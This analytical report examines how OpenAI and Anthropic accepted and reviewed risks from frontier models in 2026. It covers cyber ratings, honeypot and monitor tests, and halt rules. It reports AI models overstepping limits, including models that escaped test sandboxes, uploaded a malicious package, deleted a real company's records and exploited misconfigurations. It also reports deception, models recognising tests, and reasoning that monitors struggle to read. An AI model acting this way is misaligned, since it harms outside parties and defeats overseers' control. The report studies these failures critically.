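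After the breach, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case which could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, including some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in the breach. Engineers used the time to improve the isolation and monitoring of training runs.

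### From warning to release

On 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, stronger encryption of the model's weights, and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

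Later tests strongly supported the rating. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took control of the host computer when a hardened browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

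OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber capability because it had observed the dangerous ability, whereas its High ratings in biology were precautionary. The case for releasing Astra therefore depended almost entirely on the safeguards, which makes the release the most demanding known test of what OpenAI means by "sufficiently minimize".

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. In the same post, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model on 3 September.

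### Safeguards against malicious users

OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" people from using Astra to write exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. The main figure it gave was Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. As in biology, the true improvement may be smaller, because OpenAI designed at least some of the attacks to beat earlier models.

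A failure rate of 8.5% would be more worrying in cybersecurity than in biology, because an attacker needs only one good exploit, which can then work on every computer with the same flaw. But building such an exploit takes a long series of steps, and each one gives OpenAI's filters and account monitoring another chance to detect the attempt. The refusal rate measures only the model's own behaviour, before those other layers act.

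OpenAI also ran a more realistic test of how Astra handles a determined attacker. Automated attackers held conversations with Astra and changed their approach after each answer. Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. It did better than earlier models, including against attackers quite unlike those OpenAI had used in training.

Restricting access probably reduced the risk more than the refusals did. At launch, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and it planned to admit more people through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders. OpenAI's published results on writing exploits show what Astra could do with Daybreak Blue access, so they don't show what an ordinary customer would get. For accounts it considered higher-risk, OpenAI made the model refuse a wider range of requests. So OpenAI trusted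 selected users with the most dangerous uses and relied on refusals and monitoring for everyone else.

These restrictions also hinder people who repair software. OpenAI admitted that the launch safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted and might interrupt work not directly related to cybersecurity. Accepting this friction was cautious, but OpenAI also said it planned to reduce the interruptions and expand access, which would change the residual risk it had accepted.

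The timing of the 1 September statement is harder to defend. OpenAI said it believed the safeguards were sufficient while it was still carrying out a new wave of red-teaming. The system card published two days later reported new rounds of automated attacks that supported the decision. The public therefore got the conclusion before these results, although OpenAI's leaders may already have seen most of them.

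### Safeguards against Astra itself

OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra might attack something without being asked to. To test this, OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into "honeypots", which tempt a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Here the shortcut was to break into the surrounding security systems instead of working on the assigned problem. Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it didn't avoid break-ins simply by giving up.

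In another test, an automated reviewer rejected a command from Astra. Astra could then stop, look for a safer way, try something similar again, or exploit a badly configured setting to bypass the reviewer. It never tried to bypass the reviewer.

These results are impressive, but the honeypot closely resembles a failure that OpenAI had just spent weeks trying to prevent, and a model could avoid that mistake and still make others. The results were less favourable in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is a good improvement, but the number of flags was still far from zero.

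On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the honeypot related to Astra's training. It added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should also consider the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring, and signs that the model sometimes detected that it was being tested. OpenAI should have included these warnings from the start, since they affect how far readers can rely on the most striking result.

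As a second layer, OpenAI monitors all external uses where Astra can use tools. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. In the API, the task stops. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's and said it was taking this trend seriously.

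### Did OpenAI follow its halt rule?

Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model only until it has specified adequate safeguards. It can resume development before it finishes building them.

OpenAI hadn't updated the framework before Astra reached this level, though it had expected to, so the framework had a rule about a Critical standard but didn't describe the standard. OpenAI's publications from August and September are the best evidence of what it was.

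| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI decided | What it published about the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause Astra work that doesn't meet new security requirements | A list of the types of control |
| 18 August | Keep its largest training run on hold, but continue smaller ones | More detail on isolation and monitoring, with 30-minute targets |
| 1 September | Find Astra's safeguards sufficient | What safeguards must achieve against misuse and misalignment |
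| 3 September | Release Astra | Test results, in the system card |

OpenAI never completely halted Astra's development. On 18 August, it wrote that some of Astra's training and evaluations met the strictest security requirements, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused. Axios had reported that OpenAI would slow development "as required by the company's preparedness framework", but the framework uses the word "halt".

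One possible defence for OpenAI is that the rule didn't yet apply, because until 1 September the company had only failed to rule out Critical capability. This defence is weak, because OpenAI has said that it treats models as over the threshold when it can't rule out that capability, and a precaution is meant to apply before the danger is certain.

The better defence is that the work OpenAI continued was allowed, because the company had specified the necessary controls by 7 August and paused everything that fell short of them. This is plausible for security, since OpenAI could hardly have sorted its workloads into compliant and non-compliant ones without requirements to check them against. It is less clear for misuse. On 7 August, OpenAI said only that it was testing its safeguards more heavily so that they would be appropriate for such a model. It first publicly described what the safeguards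 had to prevent on 1 September, when it also announced that they were good enough. It had already restarted a large training run on 28 August, after it had, by its own account, put new safety and security requirements in place.

OpenAI probably served the purpose of the rule, because it delayed a valuable model and improved its security before continuing. Outsiders can't check whether it followed the rule's wording, because it hasn't published a full Critical standard with the level each safeguard had to reach. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreak tests, which would have met a target of 90% set in July but not one of 95%. If there was no target, someone decided that 91.5% was enough after seeing the result.

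### The missing new version

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework, but it doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. When it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient on 1 September, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 update.

The delay is understandable. The Hugging Face breach showed that training and testing can themselves be dangerous, but most of the framework's detailed guidance concerns deployment. A hurried revision might also have locked in whatever controls engineers had built that month. But OpenAI could have published a short interim standard for Critical models before applying it to one, and revised it later.

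On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework to codify this requirement. As far as the public can tell, this rule would be stricter than the one OpenAI had applied to its own large run a month earlier.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed it wouldn't. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what users asked for without checking with them. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*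 that the model promised to be much better at handling tasks without human help. That would have made the misbehaviour more dangerous, because fewer people would have been watching.

OpenAI applied its standard to a finished model and refused to clear it for release, which is good evidence that the standard places some limit on what the company will release, even if its wording is vague.

It also suggests that OpenAI treats alignment more strictly than the written framework does. The framework lists several claims that can show a misaligned model is safe enough, including reliable oversight. When GPT-5 had an unpatched jailbreak, OpenAI argued that its monitoring would catch anyone who developed it. By late September it had monitors that could stop Astra's unauthorised actions, and could have made a similar argument for GPT-6.1 Astra. It evidently didn't think that was enough, which fits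 its 1 September statement that such monitoring "cannot replace good alignment". In practice, a Critical model may have to be both acceptably well behaved and well monitored, although the framework would let OpenAI rely on monitoring alone.

Outsiders still don't know what standard a model has to meet, though "didn't quite meet" suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra came close. OpenAI may mainly ask whether a new model behaves better than the last one. Most of its published evidence for GPT-6 Astra compared the model's behaviour with Sol's. Such a rule would keep behaviour from getting worse between releases, but it wouldn't show that the first model's behaviour was acceptable. It could also let the risk grow, since a more capable model can do more damage at the same rate of misbehaviour.

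Refusing this release was also easier than refusing GPT-6 Astra would have been, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and customers already had a leading model to use. The decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a competitor were ahead and OpenAI had nothing else to sell.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the new version of Sol on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. Both models are at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Less than three months earlier, a Critical rating had interrupted OpenAI's research.

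OpenAI had made its internal procedures more specific by 18 November, when it described them in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must now pass one safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system automatically pauses the model's work. In August, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before the pause.

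OpenAI had already needed this kind of protection again when its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The monitoring worked this time, but the isolation had failed again, weeks after OpenAI strengthened it. According to EconoTimes, California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents had escaped their test environments, and asked for a court order requiring safeguards.

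OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It can refuse a release without publishing those standards, but outsiders then can't judge how much GPT-6.2 Astra had to improve to be released. Both models' scores on the same alignment tests would at least show roughly where OpenAI set the threshold.

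## How is the risk from a misaligned model accepted?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved. Developers have much less evidence for judging this kind of risk than for judging misuse. For misuse, a company can count the accounts it has banned, study past attacks and pay people to break its filters. Nobody has a comparable count of misaligned models, and no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe from which developers could estimate how often to expect one.

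The harm might also come long after the act that caused it. Anthropic's assessments mostly concern "sabotage", meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model helping with safety research might skew the results, leading the company to trust a later, more dangerous model. If that model then caused a disaster, investigators might never trace it back to the first model.

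Passing tests doesn't rule out sabotage. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test tasks without sabotaging any (the figures are invented). That gives 95% confidence that it would sabotage fewer than about 3 in 10,000. If staff give it 10 million tasks a year, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 3,000 acts of sabotage. Even that limit holds only if the model behaves the same way at work as in tests, and a model that recognises a test may not.

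Developers have more control over a model that may be misaligned than over a terrorist. They can retrain the model, read much of its reasoning and decide which systems it can reach.

### The claims a developer can make

As it does for malicious users, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists claims that the company can make about a misaligned model. There are five.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
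|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harm alone | Tests of how well it works without direction |
| Value alignment | The model avoids causing harm in new situations, even without instructions | Red-teaming, and reports from past use |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
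| Reliable oversight | People and other AI systems detect and stop harmful actions | Trials in which red-teamers play or train a hostile agent |
| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need | Red-teaming of the containment |

The claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities is the easiest to test, but also the first to stop being true as models improve. OpenAI could hardly make this claim about GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for its ability to attack computer systems.

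Value alignment and instruction alignment both depend on the model's good behaviour, so a model that behaves well only in tests could make either claim look true. OpenAI's standard for value alignment is again vague, since it asks for "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. Oversight and system architecture depend on the developer's engineering rather than the model's intentions, and OpenAI's engineering failed when its models reached Hugging Face.

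OpenAI doesn't ask for these claims about every dangerous model. Under the April 2025 text, a model rated High for cyberattacks needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. A model rated High for speeding up AI research needs only security controls, although it would have unusually good opportunities to interfere with its successors. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the High rating for AI research in November 2026, but the gap probably didn't matter because the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity triggered the stricter requirement.

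### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first full assessment of the risk from a misaligned model, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025). The report describes the assessment as practice for obligations that might come later. Anthropic's policy at the time required a case about misalignment only for a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, and the company had found that Claude Opus 4 couldn't.

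In its full report, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, even when told to. Anthropic also thought the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations, though it might still do something clearly misaligned in rare cases. Monitoring and security added some protection, and the model resembled earlier ones that people had used widely without any sign of serious sabotage.

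In OpenAI's terms, Anthropic relied heavily on the model's lack of capability, and partly on its values and the company's oversight. Anthropic called all three "load-bearing" and warned that a substantial change in any one could greatly increase the risk. This makes its argument more fragile than one based on independent safeguards, any one of which could stop an attack.

Anthropic then examined nine specific routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research and attempts to sway decisions in major governments. A leak of confidential information was the least well covered, but Anthropic expected it to contribute much less to a catastrophe than the more direct routes. Anthropic was not confident about how the routes ranked by expected harm.

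Anthropic says little in the report about why it accepted the remaining risk. No release depended on that judgment, because Opus 4 had been on sale since May. Anthropic did list ways to reduce the risk further. It estimated that a monitor able to interrupt the model during internal use could cut the risk by more than a factor of ten, and that add-on monitoring for experimental agents could cut it by up to half. It implied that the risk was already small enough to leave even the tenfold reduction for later, but it didn't argue for that.

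The report also didn't cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had already released by the time it published the finding. Anthropic had seen signs that these newer models could sometimes tell a test from real use, and it expected near-future models to be able to subvert many of its methods.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic kept the words "very low" for most of the following year, while its models became much more capable.

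| Assessment | Models | Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not completely negligible" |
| Sabotage Risk Report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Models in use at the time | "Very low" |
| Alignment Risk Update, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
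| System card, corrected June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Very low" |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | "Low" |

Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February because it had promised a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It made that promise because it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold at which such a report is compulsory. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* gave three grounds for accepting the risk. Experience with earlier models and their training suggested that dangerous goals were unlikely, an alignment assessment found no coherent dangerous goals, and the model wasn't able to undermine that assessment. The third ground still relied partly on the model's limited reliability at complex tasks. Anthropic's Risk Report of the same month followed the same structure.

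In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described Claude Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model so far but said it posed more risk than earlier models. Both can be true. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but could do four times the damage each time, it poses twice the risk. A developer that reports only how often its models misbehave could therefore miss an increase in risk.

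In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This counts in favour of the reports, since the company changed its conclusion when the evidence got worse.

Anthropic's grounds for accepting the risk had also changed. By August, according to Axios, its staff were using Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing data. The company could no longer rely much on its models being incompetent. Its August report begins its argument with a narrower claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to assess and restrain them. It is much harder to show that a competent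 model can't hide something than to show that a weaker model can't finish a long task.

### How Anthropic arrived at "low"

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how the August report breaks the risk down. Anthropic separates the misalignment it already knows about from two kinds that might exist unnoticed. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in particular ones. The risk from each is a product:

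Risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm to expect if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic fills in the formula with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance and harm | Share of harm not prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Known | High chance, low harm | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low chance, harm not stated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm | Low |

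The known kind of misalignment is common, but Anthropic thinks it mostly comes from models trying too hard to finish a task. When the company published the report, it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. It argued that earlier models trained in similar ways had shown no sign of the pervasive kind, and that its alignment tests would probably have found it. It was less sure about the context-dependent kind, which testers could more easily miss.

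Most of these judgments depend on the claim about covert capabilities. The fact that nobody has seen serious misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any if the model couldn't hide it, but very weak evidence if it could. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

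The formula leaves out two risks: harm by a route that Anthropic hasn't thought of, and misalignment that somebody creates deliberately. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the arguments about both unsatisfying, and summarises the first argument as little more than a statement that the company tried its best to think of every route. That criticism is fair, although no developer could prove that its list of dangers was complete.

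Anthropic thought its arguments probably still justified rating the risk "very low", but chose "low" as a precaution. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, would lean towards "medium". He also noticed that the total risk can't be "very low" if Anthropic rates one part of it, the risk from deliberately created misalignment, as "low". Anthropic seems to have chosen some of its ratings without checking that they were consistent.

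METR's review gives only limited independent support for Anthropic's risk rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report and called the review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the stated facts justified the rating, but they couldn't check those facts against Anthropic's records. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Separately, thezvi reported that a METR staff member tested Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. None were as severe as those the company already knew about, which meant that the known weaknesses were serious.

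### What does "low" allow?

In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. While the danger is barely plausible, the argument can be simple and rest largely on what the models are unable to do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, developers should add evidence from monitoring, restrictions and tests of the model's inclinations.

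For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence, because the models may have produced much of that evidence and could have manipulated it. The August report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. According to thezvi, Claude raised a concern that the company's training might have taught models to do well on its alignment tests. The review may have found a real weakness, but it would be poor evidence that Claude was safe.

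Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation on sabotage but doesn't guarantee it, since models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. The policy doesn't specify which risk rating would be too high. When the rating rose from "very low" to "low", no rule required the company to stop anything, and Axios reported that Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly.

The policy requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The August report discusses benefits in a separate section, but these are the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. They count in favour of almost any model the company might build, so they help little in deciding whether Model 2 in particular was worth its risk.

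### Accepting the risk during training

Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 to the public, but its staff were already using it. A model can sabotage research or break into a network before release, so approval at release comes too late for some of the risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* recognised this in 2024 and proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop (including to train) and to deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) keeps to the older idea, which covers only deployment.

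OpenAI took up the wider version in September 2026 with its guidelines on safety cases for training. It wants documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so someone would have to justify in writing the decision to accept the risk of further training.

Some of OpenAI's five claims are less useful than others in a safety case for training. A partly trained model's behavior may change after another week of training, so evidence about its values goes out of date quickly. Its abilities may also grow during the run. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on containment and oversight, and has to be able to stop the run if the safety case's assumptions fail. If the run lasts months, the developer also has to update the documentation along the way.

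Since OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration, the first documents probably won't make a full argument that the training is safe. They could still be useful if they record which claims the developer is relying on and give someone the authority to refuse approval. If no one has that authority, an engineer could fill in the document correctly and then continue a dangerous run.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes its risk process for meeting its legal duties. In some cases, the process covers risks from a model getting around oversight even when the model is deployed only inside the company.

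Anthropic reviews its models before staff start using them widely. For Model 2, thezvi reports, the company began with limited use in places where it had better controls. The review was much shorter than a full risk assessment. It consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved, and most of the evidence came from older versions of the model. A quick review is better than none, but the company conducts it when it knows least about the model.

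The public may hear about such a model even later, because Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. Staff could be using the model throughout that time.

### Words or numbers?

Anthropic's best reason for describing the risk in words is that its experts don't agree on a number. In the pilot, Anthropic wrote that it didn't understand the routes to harm well enough "to reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate". Suppose, for illustration, that three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. The average is about 1.7% and the middle estimate is 0.1%. If a company published either figure, it would look like a measurement, and newspapers would repeat it without the three guesses behind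 it. But the figure would depend mainly on how the company had combined those guesses.

But words can hide a disagreement just as large. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% and another 5%. If "somewhat likely to be mitigated" leaves between 20% and 50% of the harm, the same wording could describe a chance of unmitigated harm anywhere from 0.02% to 2.5%, a 125-fold range.

The meaning of a risk rating can also change without anyone noticing. Anthropic used almost the same phrase for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, then kept "very low" for Mythos Preview while saying the risk had gone up. As thezvi points out, the ratings have no strict definitions. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the summary had given the alignment risk as "low" and a later section as "very low". This was probably a drafting error, but an outsider with only the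 evidence in the card couldn't have worked out which rating was the mistake. Two months later, the official rating was "low".

Anthropic's "not negligible" also has no reference point like the lightning deaths that Britain's Health and Safety Executive used to illustrate a negligible risk.

Anthropic uses numbers in other parts of its reasoning. It estimated how much new monitoring would reduce the risk, which is easier than estimating the risk itself because it doesn't require knowing the starting level. In the pilot, Anthropic also gave numerical conditions that would put its conclusion in doubt. One was a new model whose reasoning had improved by at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace. Another was the use of a model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could meaningfully see its behaviour. People inside the company could check both conditions, unlike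 the judgement that the risk was "very low", which nobody could check.

Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026 as documents that "quantify risk", but it has continued to rate misalignment risk in words. It could define each word as a wide range of probabilities. For instance, "very low" might mean less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to a catastrophe, and "low" between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Experts who couldn't agree on a figure might agree on a range, and if they couldn't, the company could publish the spread of their estimates. The ranges would let outsiders see when a word had changed its meaning and decide whether they would accept a "low" risk that could be as high as 1 in 100 a year, though the estimates themselves would be no more accurate.

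## When must an accepted risk be reconsidered?

A developer accepts a risk based on what it knows at the time, and its reasons can stop being true while the model is still on sale. Anthropic's "low" rating, for example, described its models as they stood on 15 July 2026. Someone may later publish a jailbreak, or a filter may stop running without anybody noticing. Developers have promised to reconsider the risk in some of these cases, but the promises mostly depend on the developer finding out that something has gone wrong.

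### What obliges a developer to look again

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | "Reasonable evidence" that safeguards aren't working as expected | Check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | A change that makes an old report no longer reasonably applicable, such as releasing the weights | Assess the new deployment |
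| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined" | Reassess the risk and update the Model Report |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Every six months, for its most capable models | Decide whether to update the Model Report |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 of its policy | Three to six months since the last Risk Report | Publish a new one covering every public model |
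| Anthropic, version 3.4 of its policy | A new model significantly more capable, or for internal models significantly riskier, than any it has analysed publicly | Publish a separate analysis |

The first rule is the most direct, but OpenAI sets no deadline for the review and doesn't say whether the model stays on sale in the meantime.

OpenAI adopted the two rules about Model Reports to follow the EU Code. A serious incident, further training or a riskier use of the model could trigger the first rule. At the six-monthly check, OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

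The first exception is weak because a model can stay the same while the danger from it grows. Suppose a new attack tool cuts the time to find a jailbreak from a week to an hour (the figures are invented). The model's capabilities haven't changed, so the six-monthly check wouldn't require an update. The "materially undermined" rule should still apply, but only if OpenAI hears about the tool and thinks it matters enough.

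Anthropic's cycle is better in this respect because each Risk Report must analyse the remaining risk from all public models, including those that haven't changed. The company must also report where its safeguards departed from the previous report's description, and whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. But both triggers for an analysis between reports concern new models, so if a safeguard on an old model fails, the policy lets the company wait for the next report, which could be almost six months away.

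### Does any acceptance expire?

None of these risk acceptances expires automatically. Anthropic would break its own policy by publishing a Risk Report late, but its models would stay on sale. Some government computer systems, by contrast, lose their authorisation after a fixed period unless an official renews it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for "recurrent authorization" of AI models too. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring, so an approval based on a day of tests probably shouldn't last indefinitely.

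At present, an approval stands until somebody finds evidence of a problem and persuades the company to reopen its decision. If approvals expired, anyone who wanted to continue would have to make the case for doing so.

Renewing an approval would not help if the reviewers asked the same questions as before. Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report, a periodic review, while its biological filters were off for outside contractors. Anthropic missed the fault because, as it admitted in comments quoted by The Next Web, the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

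### What the Claude incidents contradicted

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to the company published by the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and found a fourth in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

In each incident, a Claude model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name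 to its fictional target and deleted records there. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

| What Anthropic had relied on | What the incidents showed | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment's configuration would contain the model | One error exposed the internet | Checks before each evaluation, and a classifier that blocks escape attempts |
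| Staff or monitors would notice a serious incident | The January incident went unnoticed until August | Real-time monitoring of evaluations |
| Audits before release would reveal misalignment this severe | The audits gave no warning | New tests, including a misconfigured task with no permitted solution |
| The model's written reasoning showed what it believed | Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation | More methods of analysis, and work on monitors that are harder to mislead |

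The last assumption had also shaped Anthropic's first account of the incidents. In July, the company called them closer to operational failures because the models had apparently thought their targets were simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September. When researchers ran replays that made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

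All four incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release. So when it released Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, it probably already had transcripts that contradicted its audits, but nobody had read them closely enough to notice.

This also weakens a reason outside reviewers gave for trusting the audits. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By then the early version had already broken into real systems. The break-in doesn't overturn METR's conclusion, since it happened in a test with safeguards off, and Anthropic's preliminary view is that it was no worse than the other three incidents. But the absence of known incidents is less reassuring when a serious one can go unnoticed for about seven months.

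### Did Anthropic revise its earlier decisions?

Anthropic changed its ratings and testing but left its models available. It raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August. A Claude model with access to internal discussions called the change "genuinely contested inside the company" in a review described by The Next Web.

The policy had not yet strictly required Anthropic to take the incidents into account, because the report covered the period up to 15 July, before Anthropic found them. thezvi remarks that a one-month gap between the end of the reporting period and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

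Anthropic reopened its decisions about testing and training. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. But at the end of August, partners still had access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards while the company was drafting practices for them to follow.

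The best argument for keeping the public models on sale is that they have filters the test versions lacked. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own products after the Hugging Face breach. This is a good reason to keep Fable 5 available, but it doesn't apply to partners who use Mythos 5 without those filters. In their case, Anthropic has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and the partners' precautions.

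In a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30% of comparable tests, which is better but still not reassuring. Anthropic cautions that these models acted only after saying, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so the results may not carry over to real systems.

The UK AI Security Institute had reported another incident on 4 August, from a test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. In October, Anthropic assessed the incident and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That description fits poorly with one of the August report's main reasons for a low rating, which was that known misalignment mostly came from models trying too hard to finish a task. Yet the policy did not require Anthropic to revisit the rating before its next Risk Report,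 due by mid-February 2027.

A company can also avoid reopening a decision by moving the threshold. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the old version covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, while the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In the August report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give attackers significant help but concludes that they don't meet the new definition. Crossing the threshold wouldn't have forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, since its policy would only have required it to extend existing protections to more uses. Still, thezvi is right that a company should need much better evidence to relax a threshold when one of its own models is close to crossing it.

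### A jailbreak found after release

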